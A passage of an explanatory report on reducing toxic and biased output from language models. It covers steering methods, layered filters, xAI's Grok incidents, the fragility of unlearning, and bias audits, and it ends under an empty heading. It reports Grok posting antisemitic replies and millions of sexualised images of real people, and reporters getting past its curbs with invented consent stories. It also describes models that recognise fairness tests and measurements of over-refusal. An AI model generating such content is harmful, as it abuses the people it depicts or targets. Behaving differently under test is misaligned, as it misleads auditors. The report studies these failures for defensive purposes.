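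These prompts are a stress test, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users would see abuse. The training and test prompts also came from the same dataset, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Even so, the worst response after training scored 90.6 out of 100, compared with 96.8 before. The original model missed no toxic statements in a separate classification test, but this ability evidently did not stop it from producing abuse.

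Later training can undo these gains, even if it has nothing to do with toxicity. After safety post-training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request, but the 38.8% for the standard model comes from a test after a little more training on school mathematics problems. In their survey of multilingual models, Dan and colleagues describe a similar effect when developers use harmless text to teach a finished model a new language. A business that customises a model should repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the original developer reported good results.

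### Steering the model while it writes

Steering methods intervene each time the model generates text and leave the model's weights unchanged. DExperts, published in 2021, does this with two helper models, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a correction:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α

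The exponent α sets the strength of the adjustment. If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is one quarter, and an α of 1.5 reduces the word's weight to an eighth of its original value.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*) repeated the method on the smallest GPT-2, with one continuation per prompt. On a subset of *RealToxicityPrompts*, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero, so the published gain held up for fairly ordinary prompts. On ToxiGen, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues interpret this as a weakness against implicit hate, but they did not test the unsteered model on the same prompts, so the method may have helped a lot there or hardly at all. Perspective, which they used to score toxicity, also misses much implicit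 hate.

The replication confirms that DExperts slows generation. Each continuation took about 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2, because three models had to run instead of one. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds. The higher limit on continuation length, 30 tokens instead of 20, would explain most of that rise, though the paper attributes it to the difficulty of the prompts. The study did not measure fluency, so it can't confirm that DExperts preserves it.

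DExperts does much worse on hard prompts. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested it with a larger GPT-2 on the 1,199 prompts that *RealToxicityPrompts* classes as challenging. DExperts reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of three from 63.9% to 56.2%. SASA, a newer method, barely changed the rate.

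Part of the difference may come from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Surana and colleagues used 1.0, while Saglam and Kalogerias used 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks the most likely word. If a toxic word is 20 times as likely as the alternative, cutting its weight to an eighth still leaves it 2.5 times as likely, and at low temperature the model will keep choosing it. Results also depend on the model. In tests by Shao and colleagues, DExperts reduced GPT2-XL's toxicity probability only from 0.54 to 0.48 but halved that of Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose from 10.7 to 28.2.

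Saglam and Kalogerias propose a different method, TIDE, which adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt. It makes small random changes to the representation, scores the toxicity of the continuation each one produces, and shifts the representation in the direction that lowers toxicity. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. With TIDE, 0.3% of the challenging prompts led to a toxic continuation, but perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5.

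The 0.3% figure makes TIDE look better than it is, because TIDE searches for text that Perspective scores below 0.5 and the test counts text that Perspective scores above 0.5. TIDE's average worst score per prompt was 0.156, about the same as the 0.159 for RAD, an older method, at a medium setting, although RAD's text was somewhat less fluent. TIDE still compared well with its rivals when Detoxify was used to score the text instead. TIDE can take up to nine seconds, compared with about one for RAD. Anyone who uses it after December 2026 will need a scorer other than Perspective.

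Other methods change the activations directly, as Li and colleagues did with OLMo. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated which of a model's attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) caused toxic output, and shifted only those heads' activations. On prompts derived from ToxiGen, Llama 3 8B's average toxicity score fell from 0.250 to 0.183 with no change in perplexity.

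Stronger settings made the text much less fluent. On another dataset, the strongest setting cut the toxicity score from 0.475 to 0.011, but it more than doubled perplexity and lowered an automatic fluency rating from 1.47 to 0.45. Wang and colleagues also asked two people to rate 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. At the moderate setting, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184. This agrees with the automatic scores, but it is a difference of only three or four outputs out of 60.

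### System prompts

A system prompt is the easiest layer to change, since it needs no training and hardly slows the answer. Li and colleagues put an instruction before the text asking for respectful, unbiased output free of toxic content. This lowered the clean OLMo model's score from 41.4 to 32.1 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 31.0 on RealToxicityPrompts.

OLMo-1B was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so an assistant should respond to them more reliably. But a careless line in an operator's system prompt can also weaken the developer's protections, so a system prompt is a poor defence on its own.

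### Filters on requests and responses

The last layer consists of filters that run outside the model. A request filter can block a question before the model runs, but only by predicting from the question what the answer will contain. A response filter can check the answer itself, but the user then has to wait for the check or may see text that later disappears. Determined users can sometimes get past both filters, which is a reason to keep the earlier layers.

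If toxic content is rare, most of the content that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose an assistant produces one million responses, of which 0.1% are toxic, and a filter catches 95% of the toxic responses but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter would block 950 toxic responses and 9,990 harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 toxic responses, it stops 950 and lets 50 through.
- Of the 999,000 harmless responses, it blocks 9,990.

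The filter cut the share of toxic responses among those users see from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. But it blocked 10,940 responses, and only about 9% of them were toxic. For at least half of the blocked responses to be toxic, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 harmless responses.

The assumed error rate of 1% is close to the best result in a test by Zhang, Jiang and Zou, who asked nine open language models to classify 10,000 statements from the ToxiGen dataset. The best model, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless statements, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B flagged 3.7% and the older Llama 2 7B flagged 46.4%. These were general models given a short instruction, so a purpose-built filter may do better, and everyday conversation may contain fewer borderline cases than ToxiGen.

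A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier checks only the 10,940 flagged responses, and confirms 95% of the toxic ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The system would then block about 900 toxic responses and 500 harmless ones, and the slower classifier would process only 1.1% of the traffic. But if both classifiers react to the same words, the second will repeat many of the first one's false positives.

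The developer can also have a model rewrite a flagged response instead of withholding it. This spares the user a refusal, but rewriting may change the meaning. Dan and colleagues warn that in a multilingual product, detoxifying text through an English translation can also erase nuances that matter in the original culture.

The tolerable number of false positives depends on the product. A homework helper for young children might accept ten wrongly blocked answers to prevent one slur. A service for people reporting harassment could not accept that many, because it would turn away the people it is meant to help.

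### Who gets blocked

An average error rate can hide a much higher one for a small group. In the example above, suppose that 2% of the harmless responses discuss being gay or transgender. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of those and 0.8% of the rest, its overall rate is still about 1%, but that 2% accounts for a fifth of all false positives. If the errors are independent, someone who has ten such exchanges has about a 65% chance of losing at least one answer, compared with about 8% for someone who has ten exchanges on other topics.

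This pattern is realistic, although the numbers are invented. *Lost in Moderation* audited commercial moderation services and found that merely naming a minority usually raised a sentence's hate score. Surana and colleagues note that Perspective tends to score African American English as toxic.

Toxicity filters can work poorly for speakers of less-resourced languages. Dan and colleagues report that classifiers carried over from one language to another can flag harmless dialect and miss abusive local slang. Much of the safety training data comes from English, so a filter may apply English-speaking norms to expressions that are harmless elsewhere. Classifiers become even less reliable when people mix languages in one sentence, as many bilingual people do.

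The earlier layers can have the same fault. According to recent work covered by Dan and colleagues, data filters make groups that were already scarce in the training data even scarcer. Post-training can push a model towards formal, generic language, particularly in languages it handles less well. A person who writes in dialect may then get correct, polite answers in a style that nobody around them uses.

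Developers have responded partly by building filters for more languages. Dan and colleagues list several, including PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and UnityAI-Guard, which covers less-resourced Indian languages. Developers can also translate text into English and use an English classifier. This can work about as well as classifying the original text because English classifiers are more mature, but translation can lose the features that distinguish dialect from abuse. Before applying a data filter, some researchers now test whether it removes dialect disproportionately.

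A filter that covers more languages doesn't necessarily treat their speakers equally. A single threshold gives equal error rates only if the filter works equally well for everyone. To account for differences, a developer would have to measure false positives separately for each language and dialect, using harmless text that native speakers have checked, and set thresholds accordingly.

### What developers publish

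According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer removed duplicates, sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work" material, and sensitive personal information from the training data. It plans to use detection tailored to individual harms in future filtering. In post-training, it trained two models from the same base model, one for general capability and one for safety and alignment, then used both as teachers for the final model.

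A buyer can learn from this which layers exist, but not how much toxic text the data filter missed or how much harmless text it removed. Without such figures, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for the real product.

Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" to accompany every training dataset. It would show the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data and how often phrases associated with each category of harm appear per million tokens. Buyers could use it to compare datasets, although the scores would reflect the errors of the classifier that produced them.

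They also tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by giving their models 300 such requests on sensitive subjects. They had GPT-4o mini sort the answers into four grades: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. These grades are useful because a model can give an evasive answer instead of refusing outright. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal, but its results section reports no apparent increase. A buyer would learn more from the refusal rates themselves, before and after the safety training and for each group of users, than from either description.

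## What can a developer remove once harmful output is public?

Filters that act before publication miss some harmful output. The developer then needs separate remedies for the output and for whatever produced it, because deleting a post doesn't change the model that generated it, and the post stays up even if the model is repaired.

| Step | What it stops or removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
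| Pause the system | All new output, including harmless output | The fault, and everything already published |
| Delete the posts | Copies on services the developer controls | Screenshots, downloads and copies elsewhere |
| Roll back a change | Behaviour that the change caused | Faults older than the change |
| Restrict a feature | Harmful use through the routes the restriction covers | Other routes to the same model |
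| Alter the system prompt | Behaviour that the old instructions triggered | The model's underlying tendencies |
| Retrain the model | Some of those tendencies | Published output and older copies of the model |

A pause is the only step that works before the developer knows the cause, so it makes sense to take it first. A rollback is nearly as quick if the developer has kept the earlier version and knows which change to reverse.

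A developer can delete only the copies it holds. A company that runs both the chatbot and the social network can delete a post for every reader, but a company that sells its model to other businesses can't delete what those businesses have stored. A platform can also compute a digital fingerprint of an image and block new uploads that match it, though cropping or editing the image may prevent a match. Before deleting anything, the developer should save a private record, because victims and investigators may need it as evidence.

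### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. It has a public account on the social network X, where it replies to users' posts. In July 2025 it published antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The main events, mostly from xAI's statement as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), were these (Pacific time):

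- **7 July, about 11 p.m.** xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot, which added a set of discarded instructions to the ones Grok was following.
- **8 July, morning.** xAI noticed the replies and began to investigate.
- **8 July, about 3 p.m.** xAI disabled the chatbot on X, 16 hours after the update. It also began deleting posts that day.
- **9 July.** Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".
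- **11 July, late evening.** xAI apologised and explained the failure. It had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

If xAI noticed the problem before noon, Grok kept posting for at least three hours while its developers looked for the cause. Pausing Grok immediately would have prevented those posts. Deleting Grok's posts could not fully remove them from public view, because The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces one of the extremist posts as a screenshot.

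xAI found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing how the output changes. It blamed three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, a chatbot following these instructions would tend to add more. xAI attributed the failure to the instructions and not to the underlying language model.

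The Decoder calls this a flimsy excuse. Musk had openly presented Grok as a political counterweight to models such as ChatGPT and wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts". The new system prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they could be supported with empirical evidence, and it told Grok to assume that the media and X users are biased. xAI had published the prompt but very little about the training data or alignment methods, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model itself was sound.

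The two accounts are largely compatible. The ablations are good evidence that the three passages triggered the behaviour, so the rollback was a sensible repair. But an instruction to be blunt and engaging doesn't mention Hitler. That content came from the model, and a different model given the same instructions might only have been rude. xAI gave no figures for how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each passage, which would have helped separate the two causes.

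### Millions of sexualised images

A larger failure began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok's public account to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

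Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, or at least 1.8 million in total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised. It estimated a total of about three million, including images of men and children.

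The centre based its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 images in its sample, each representing about 230 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classification is probably a larger source of uncertainty. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the centre used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, counted swimwear, and did not look at users' prompts. The centre's total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist, so it can't be read as a count of non-consensual images. Even if the total is much too high, the true number would still be very large.

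Every hour of delay added to the harm. Over those nine days Grok posted about 20,000 images an hour, and by the lower estimate more than 8,000 of them were sexualised images of women.

### Three restrictions and what they missed

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying users instead of pausing the feature altogether. This significantly reduced the number of images.

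On 14 January X went further, announcing that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to remove posts containing non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse, and to block users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal.

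The block on public posts largely worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis, although it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But the block didn't cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found the same gap when it analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January. Most of the conversations depicted nudity or sexual activity. This doesn't show how many involved a real person, but the researchers did find that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals.

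The most direct test is in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

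The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Grok refused outright, describing the request as inappropriate, in only seven of the 24 unsuccessful attempts. In others it returned an error message, no reply, or pictures of somebody else. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or near-identical request, so the safeguard was clearly feasible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test provides no evidence about those.

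Removal of existing images was incomplete too. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reports that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could often still open it. Deleting a post removes the page that displays the image, but the platform has to delete the stored file separately. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's own website in June 2026 and disappeared only after journalists asked about them.

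### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* (2026) reports that the Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

X's later repairs are only part of the case. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before deploying features with a critical effect on those risks. If X did not assess these risks the year before, deleting output in January could not make up for that.

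Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. The Commission has yet to rule on that argument.

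On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle still described it as undecided. PPC Land explains that the Commission could impose interim measures, accept commitments from X or find that X broke the law. The €120 million fine that X is now contesting in court came in late 2025 and was unrelated to Grok's images. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that it concerned X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive.

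### Removing behaviour from the model itself

Pausing, deleting and rewriting instructions all leave a model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. Machine unlearning tries to change them so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain material, without retraining it from scratch.

In a common version, the developer collects a "forget set" of material to remove and a "retain set" of material the model should still handle well. The developer then trains the model further to minimise

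retain loss − λ × forget loss

This keeps the model's predictions good on the retain set and makes them worse on the forget set, with λ setting the balance. Forget loss can grow without limit, so a high λ can leave the model unable to produce coherent text. Some methods therefore cap the forget loss or train the model towards a harmless answer.

Model editing is a narrower method that changes a small number of weights to alter one association. If a model keeps falsely claiming that a mayor took bribes, an edit could break the link between her name and the bribery. The developer would then have to check that the claim is also gone when users rephrase the question or ask in another language, and that the model still answers correctly about other mayors and real bribery cases. Editing is less suited to toxicity, because there is no single association to break.

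Developers can easily overestimate how well either method has worked. A model that stops giving the unwanted answer may have lost the material, or may only have stopped producing it in response to the questions tested. The ideal comparison is with a model trained from the start without the forget set, but that is practical only for small models. A more practical test is to try to bring the behaviour back, for example with a little further training. If the behaviour returns much faster than a model that never had it would learn it, the removal was superficial.

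Recent results on such tests are discouraging. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) shows that quantization can restore the material without any further training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after quantization to four bits.

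Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. These unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging everything else the model has learned. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds to one decimal place, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears.

Those two papers mainly concern knowledge, but behaviour can also persist or return. Some severe abuse remained after Zhang, Jiang and Zou's training against toxicity, and unrelated training weakened refusals in Maini and colleagues' models. Neither team used a formal unlearning method, and newer methods may do better. For now, a developer who appears to have removed a behaviour should keep the output filter and repeat the tests after every change to the model.

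### Models that people have downloaded

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. If the developer has published the weights, it can withdraw the official download, ask other sites to remove their copies and release a corrected version, but the copies people have already saved will keep working, even offline.

Users also train downloaded models further, merge them with others or compress them, then share the results under new names. A fault in the original model can pass into all of these versions, and the developer may not know they exist. The people who want the harmful behaviour also have the least reason to install a correction.

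Most of the other steps in the table also fail. Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses its system prompt and can switch off any filter supplied with it, so the developer has no feature to restrict or service to pause. Unlearning before release offers limited protection, because further training and compression undid it in these experiments, and users do both for ordinary reasons. *Deep Ignorance* found that leaving specialised knowledge out of the training data lasts better than unlearning it, but this approach lasts less well for toxicity. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should therefore train a copy further, compress it, and run the toxicity tests on the result while it can still decide not to publish.

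## How is demographic bias tested, and why do the tests disagree?

Researchers can detect demographic bias only by comparing answers, whereas a toxicity scorer can grade a single answer. They ask models stereotype questions, measure which traits a model associates with which groups, or change one demographic detail in a request and see whether the answer changes. Careful studies can reach opposite conclusions, partly because these methods measure different things and partly because small choices in test design can change the result as much as race or gender does.

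### Stereotype questions and association tests

A multiple-choice stereotype question describes a situation but leaves out the facts needed to answer. For example, a question might read, "Amina and Claire were in the shop when a purse disappeared. Who took it?" The options are Amina, Claire and "not enough information". Only the last option is correct, so a model that picks Amina much more often than Claire is relying on a stereotype. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, includes many questions of this kind.

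Such questions are easy to score and catch open stereotyping. But a model can pass by always choosing the cautious option, which a bank's loan assistant doesn't have when it assesses an applicant. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard benchmarks, including BBQ, but clear bias on less direct tests. Larger models tended to show more of this implicit bias than smaller ones. Those models are now old, but some newer ones show a similar split when the cue is dialect.

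Association tests look for links between groups and traits without asking the model for an opinion. The Word Embedding Association Test uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with related meanings have similar embeddings. For each text, the researcher calculates

score = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

Suppose a posting for a "decisive, competitive" sales manager has an average similarity of 0.42 to words such as "he" and "son", and 0.36 to words such as "she" and "daughter". Its score is the difference, 0.06. The researcher then compares two sets of texts by subtracting one set's average score from the other's and dividing by the standard deviation of all the scores.

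In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) compared embeddings of 20 job postings in "agentic" language, which stresses competition and dominance, with those of 20 in "communal" language, which stresses cooperation and support. The agentic postings were more strongly associated with male words, by 1.01 to 1.45 standard deviations. That is a large difference, but it describes associations in the embeddings, not how anyone was treated. The embedding models were also different from the chat models the researchers tested on recruitment.

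### Changing one detail

Counterfactual tests come closer to real decisions. The simplest version changes a stated attribute. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models how well an engineering recruitment advertisement matched the search "Jobs for female" and then "Jobs for male". They also tried "Jobs for women", which changes the wording but not the group. If this moves the score as much as switching to "male" does, the model may be responding to wording rather than gender.

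People rarely state their race in a job application, so researchers often change only the name on a CV, for example from "Emily Walsh" to "Lakisha Washington". Others write the same message in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), then compare the answers. AAVE is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, in which "she be working late" means that she usually works late.

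Because the rest of the request stays the same, a reliable difference between the answers must come from the cue. That difference may not be due to race or gender, since a name also suggests social class and a dialect changes the wording of the message. A counterfactual test also can't show which of two different answers was right.

### Hiring, lending and triage

For years, some name-based hiring tests have found that models favour women and minority applicants, while others have found that models penalise minority applicants. In 2026 Martin Lukk suggested that the question's format could explain the conflicting results. Models in his test favoured minority applicants when they rated requests for charitable aid one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked requests side by side.

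In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, three proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). For each domain, they presented 12 fictional profiles under 40 names each, with five names for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

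The plan contained 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three domains and three formats. With a 5% threshold, 36 tests produce about two false alarms on average even if no model is biased, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal didn't appear either.

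There may still be a small effect on ratings. On the five-point scale, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both estimates are about half the 0.090 that Lukk found for charitable aid. When two of the models could reason before answering, their average advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009, though this was a small exploratory test. Shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points, in favour of White applicants, which could easily be chance.

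### Could the test have missed a bias?

A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish either from zero. The method would therefore detect a large bias but could miss effects as small as those in dispute.

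They therefore also calculated how large a bias they could have missed. The largest ranking disparity in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions, so they aimed to rule out a difference that large. After seeing that their first sample was too small, they added 12,000 places in hiring rankings and could then rule out a difference of more than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's could exist in either. For ratings, they could rule out an effect as large as the one Lukk found in all three domains.

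Names were the only cue to race, and the models may not have connected every name with one. Each domain had only 12 profiles, so the results may not hold for very different applicants. Lukk required a strict ranking, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and this requirement may have caused part of his reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's own materials through their five models, both effects pointed the same way as in his study, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

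### Tests that models recognise

In some of the ranking tasks, the four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races. The models ranked them equal every time, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and otherwise identical applications gave the models no reason to prefer one, so the ties are weak evidence of either fairness or hidden preferences.

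The models could also identify the purpose of such a task. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. Given a list of options, the models identified the purpose as testing fairness or bias for every set of applications that were identical except for race. Without a list, they did so for 89% of these sets. A model that responds more carefully when it detects a test could pass and still discriminate in ordinary use, although this study can't show whether detecting the test changed any answers.

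To get informative rankings, the two researchers disguised the test. They mixed strong and weak applications and balanced the sets so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. When asked an open-ended question, the models now described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. When given the list of options, they identified 70% as fairness tests, but they also identified 74% of similar sets with no racial difference that way. The list evidently suggested the answer, so a researcher who used only that question would have greatly overestimated how often models recognize a disguised test.

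In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that list order matters more than race or gender, but the effects are comparable. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

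Vohra and Ravikiran almost made a similar mistake themselves. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the schedule for that check had paired Black names with weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 points under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

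### Pain management and the null baseline

In the United States, minority patients receive less treatment for pain than White patients, so a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment for different groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no such pattern in newer models. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own, and tested most configurations on another 50 written by clinicians. Each case either stated the patient's race and sex or only implied them through a name. Across 58,080 responses, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

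On the clinicians' cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is too small to matter much. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because in 68 of 238 comparisons Young and Matthews couldn't rule out a gap of five percentage points in how often a model offered them. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

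The study is especially useful because it includes a null baseline, the result expected if the suspected effect were absent. Models often change their answers when sent the same prompt twice, so Young and Matthews compared how often this happened with how often the answer changed when the patient's identity did. For Mistral AI's Ministral 3, the decision on strong opioids changed in 18.9% of pairs with different names and 16.0% of pairs with identical prompts, so the first figure alone would overstate the name's effect. Across all the configurations and outcomes in the wider study, changing the identity typically added only half a percentage point to the baseline.

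A pilot also showed that a test can hide bias by including the answer in the question. The cases initially gave the patient's pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Even a badly biased model would have passed, so Young and Matthews removed the rating. The choice of model affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%.

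### Emergency calls in two languages

Ambiguous cases leave more room for bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models assigned emergency calls to one of five priority levels. It used 15 pairs of transcripts in English and Mandarin Chinese. In the religion and race pairs, only one version included a cue, such as a hijab or the words "Black man". In the gender pairs, one version described a woman and the other a man. The study ran every version 30 times per model in each language, for a total of 19,800 outputs.

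In the six scenarios with violence in progress, the cue shifted the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the nine more ambiguous scenarios, such as an abandoned bag at a subway station, the average was 0.207. The effects of gender and race also depended on language:

| Cue | Average shift in English | Average shift in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
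| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The shifts didn't follow one stereotype. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned bag by 0.385 levels but lowered the priority of a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. When a caller described the man following her as Black, the priority fell by 0.220.

The averages in the table ignore the direction of each shift, so random variation increases them too, and ambiguous calls probably produce more of it. The design also has no control that adds a harmless detail to the description, such as a red jacket. Part of the 0.207 may therefore be unrelated to religion, gender or race. The abandoned bag case is stronger evidence, because nine of the 11 models raised its priority in English when the man appeared to be Muslim.

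### The wording of a job advertisement

Most hiring tests vary only the applicant, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi also varied the job. They asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each of 40 job postings to a man or a woman. Recommendations to women averaged 7.53 for communal postings and 6.72 for agentic ones. For men, the averages were 7.11 and 6.85, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

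Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women, but women scored only 0.13 points below men for agentic jobs and 0.42 points above them for communal jobs. The larger disparity was that the models steered women towards communal jobs such as patient care coordinator.

A similar comparison changes the result for race. Replacing inclusive wording with wording about "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style lowered the recommendations for Black candidates from 8.45 to 6.25, and for White candidates from 7.16 to 6.16. The drop was much larger for Black candidates only because the models had favoured them so strongly under inclusive wording, and they still finished slightly ahead.

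The models did rate the jobs differently when they played the job seeker. The cultural-fit wording lowered their interest ratings by 0.73 points when no race was stated, 0.68 points for a White persona, and 1.60 points for a Black persona.

These results come from models with three to eight billion parameters, which received almost no information about the candidate apart from gender or race. With so little information, a model may rely on a stereotype that it would ignore if it had a full CV. The 17 models in the pain study had a detailed case, which may be one reason they showed so little bias.

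### The same group, a different cue

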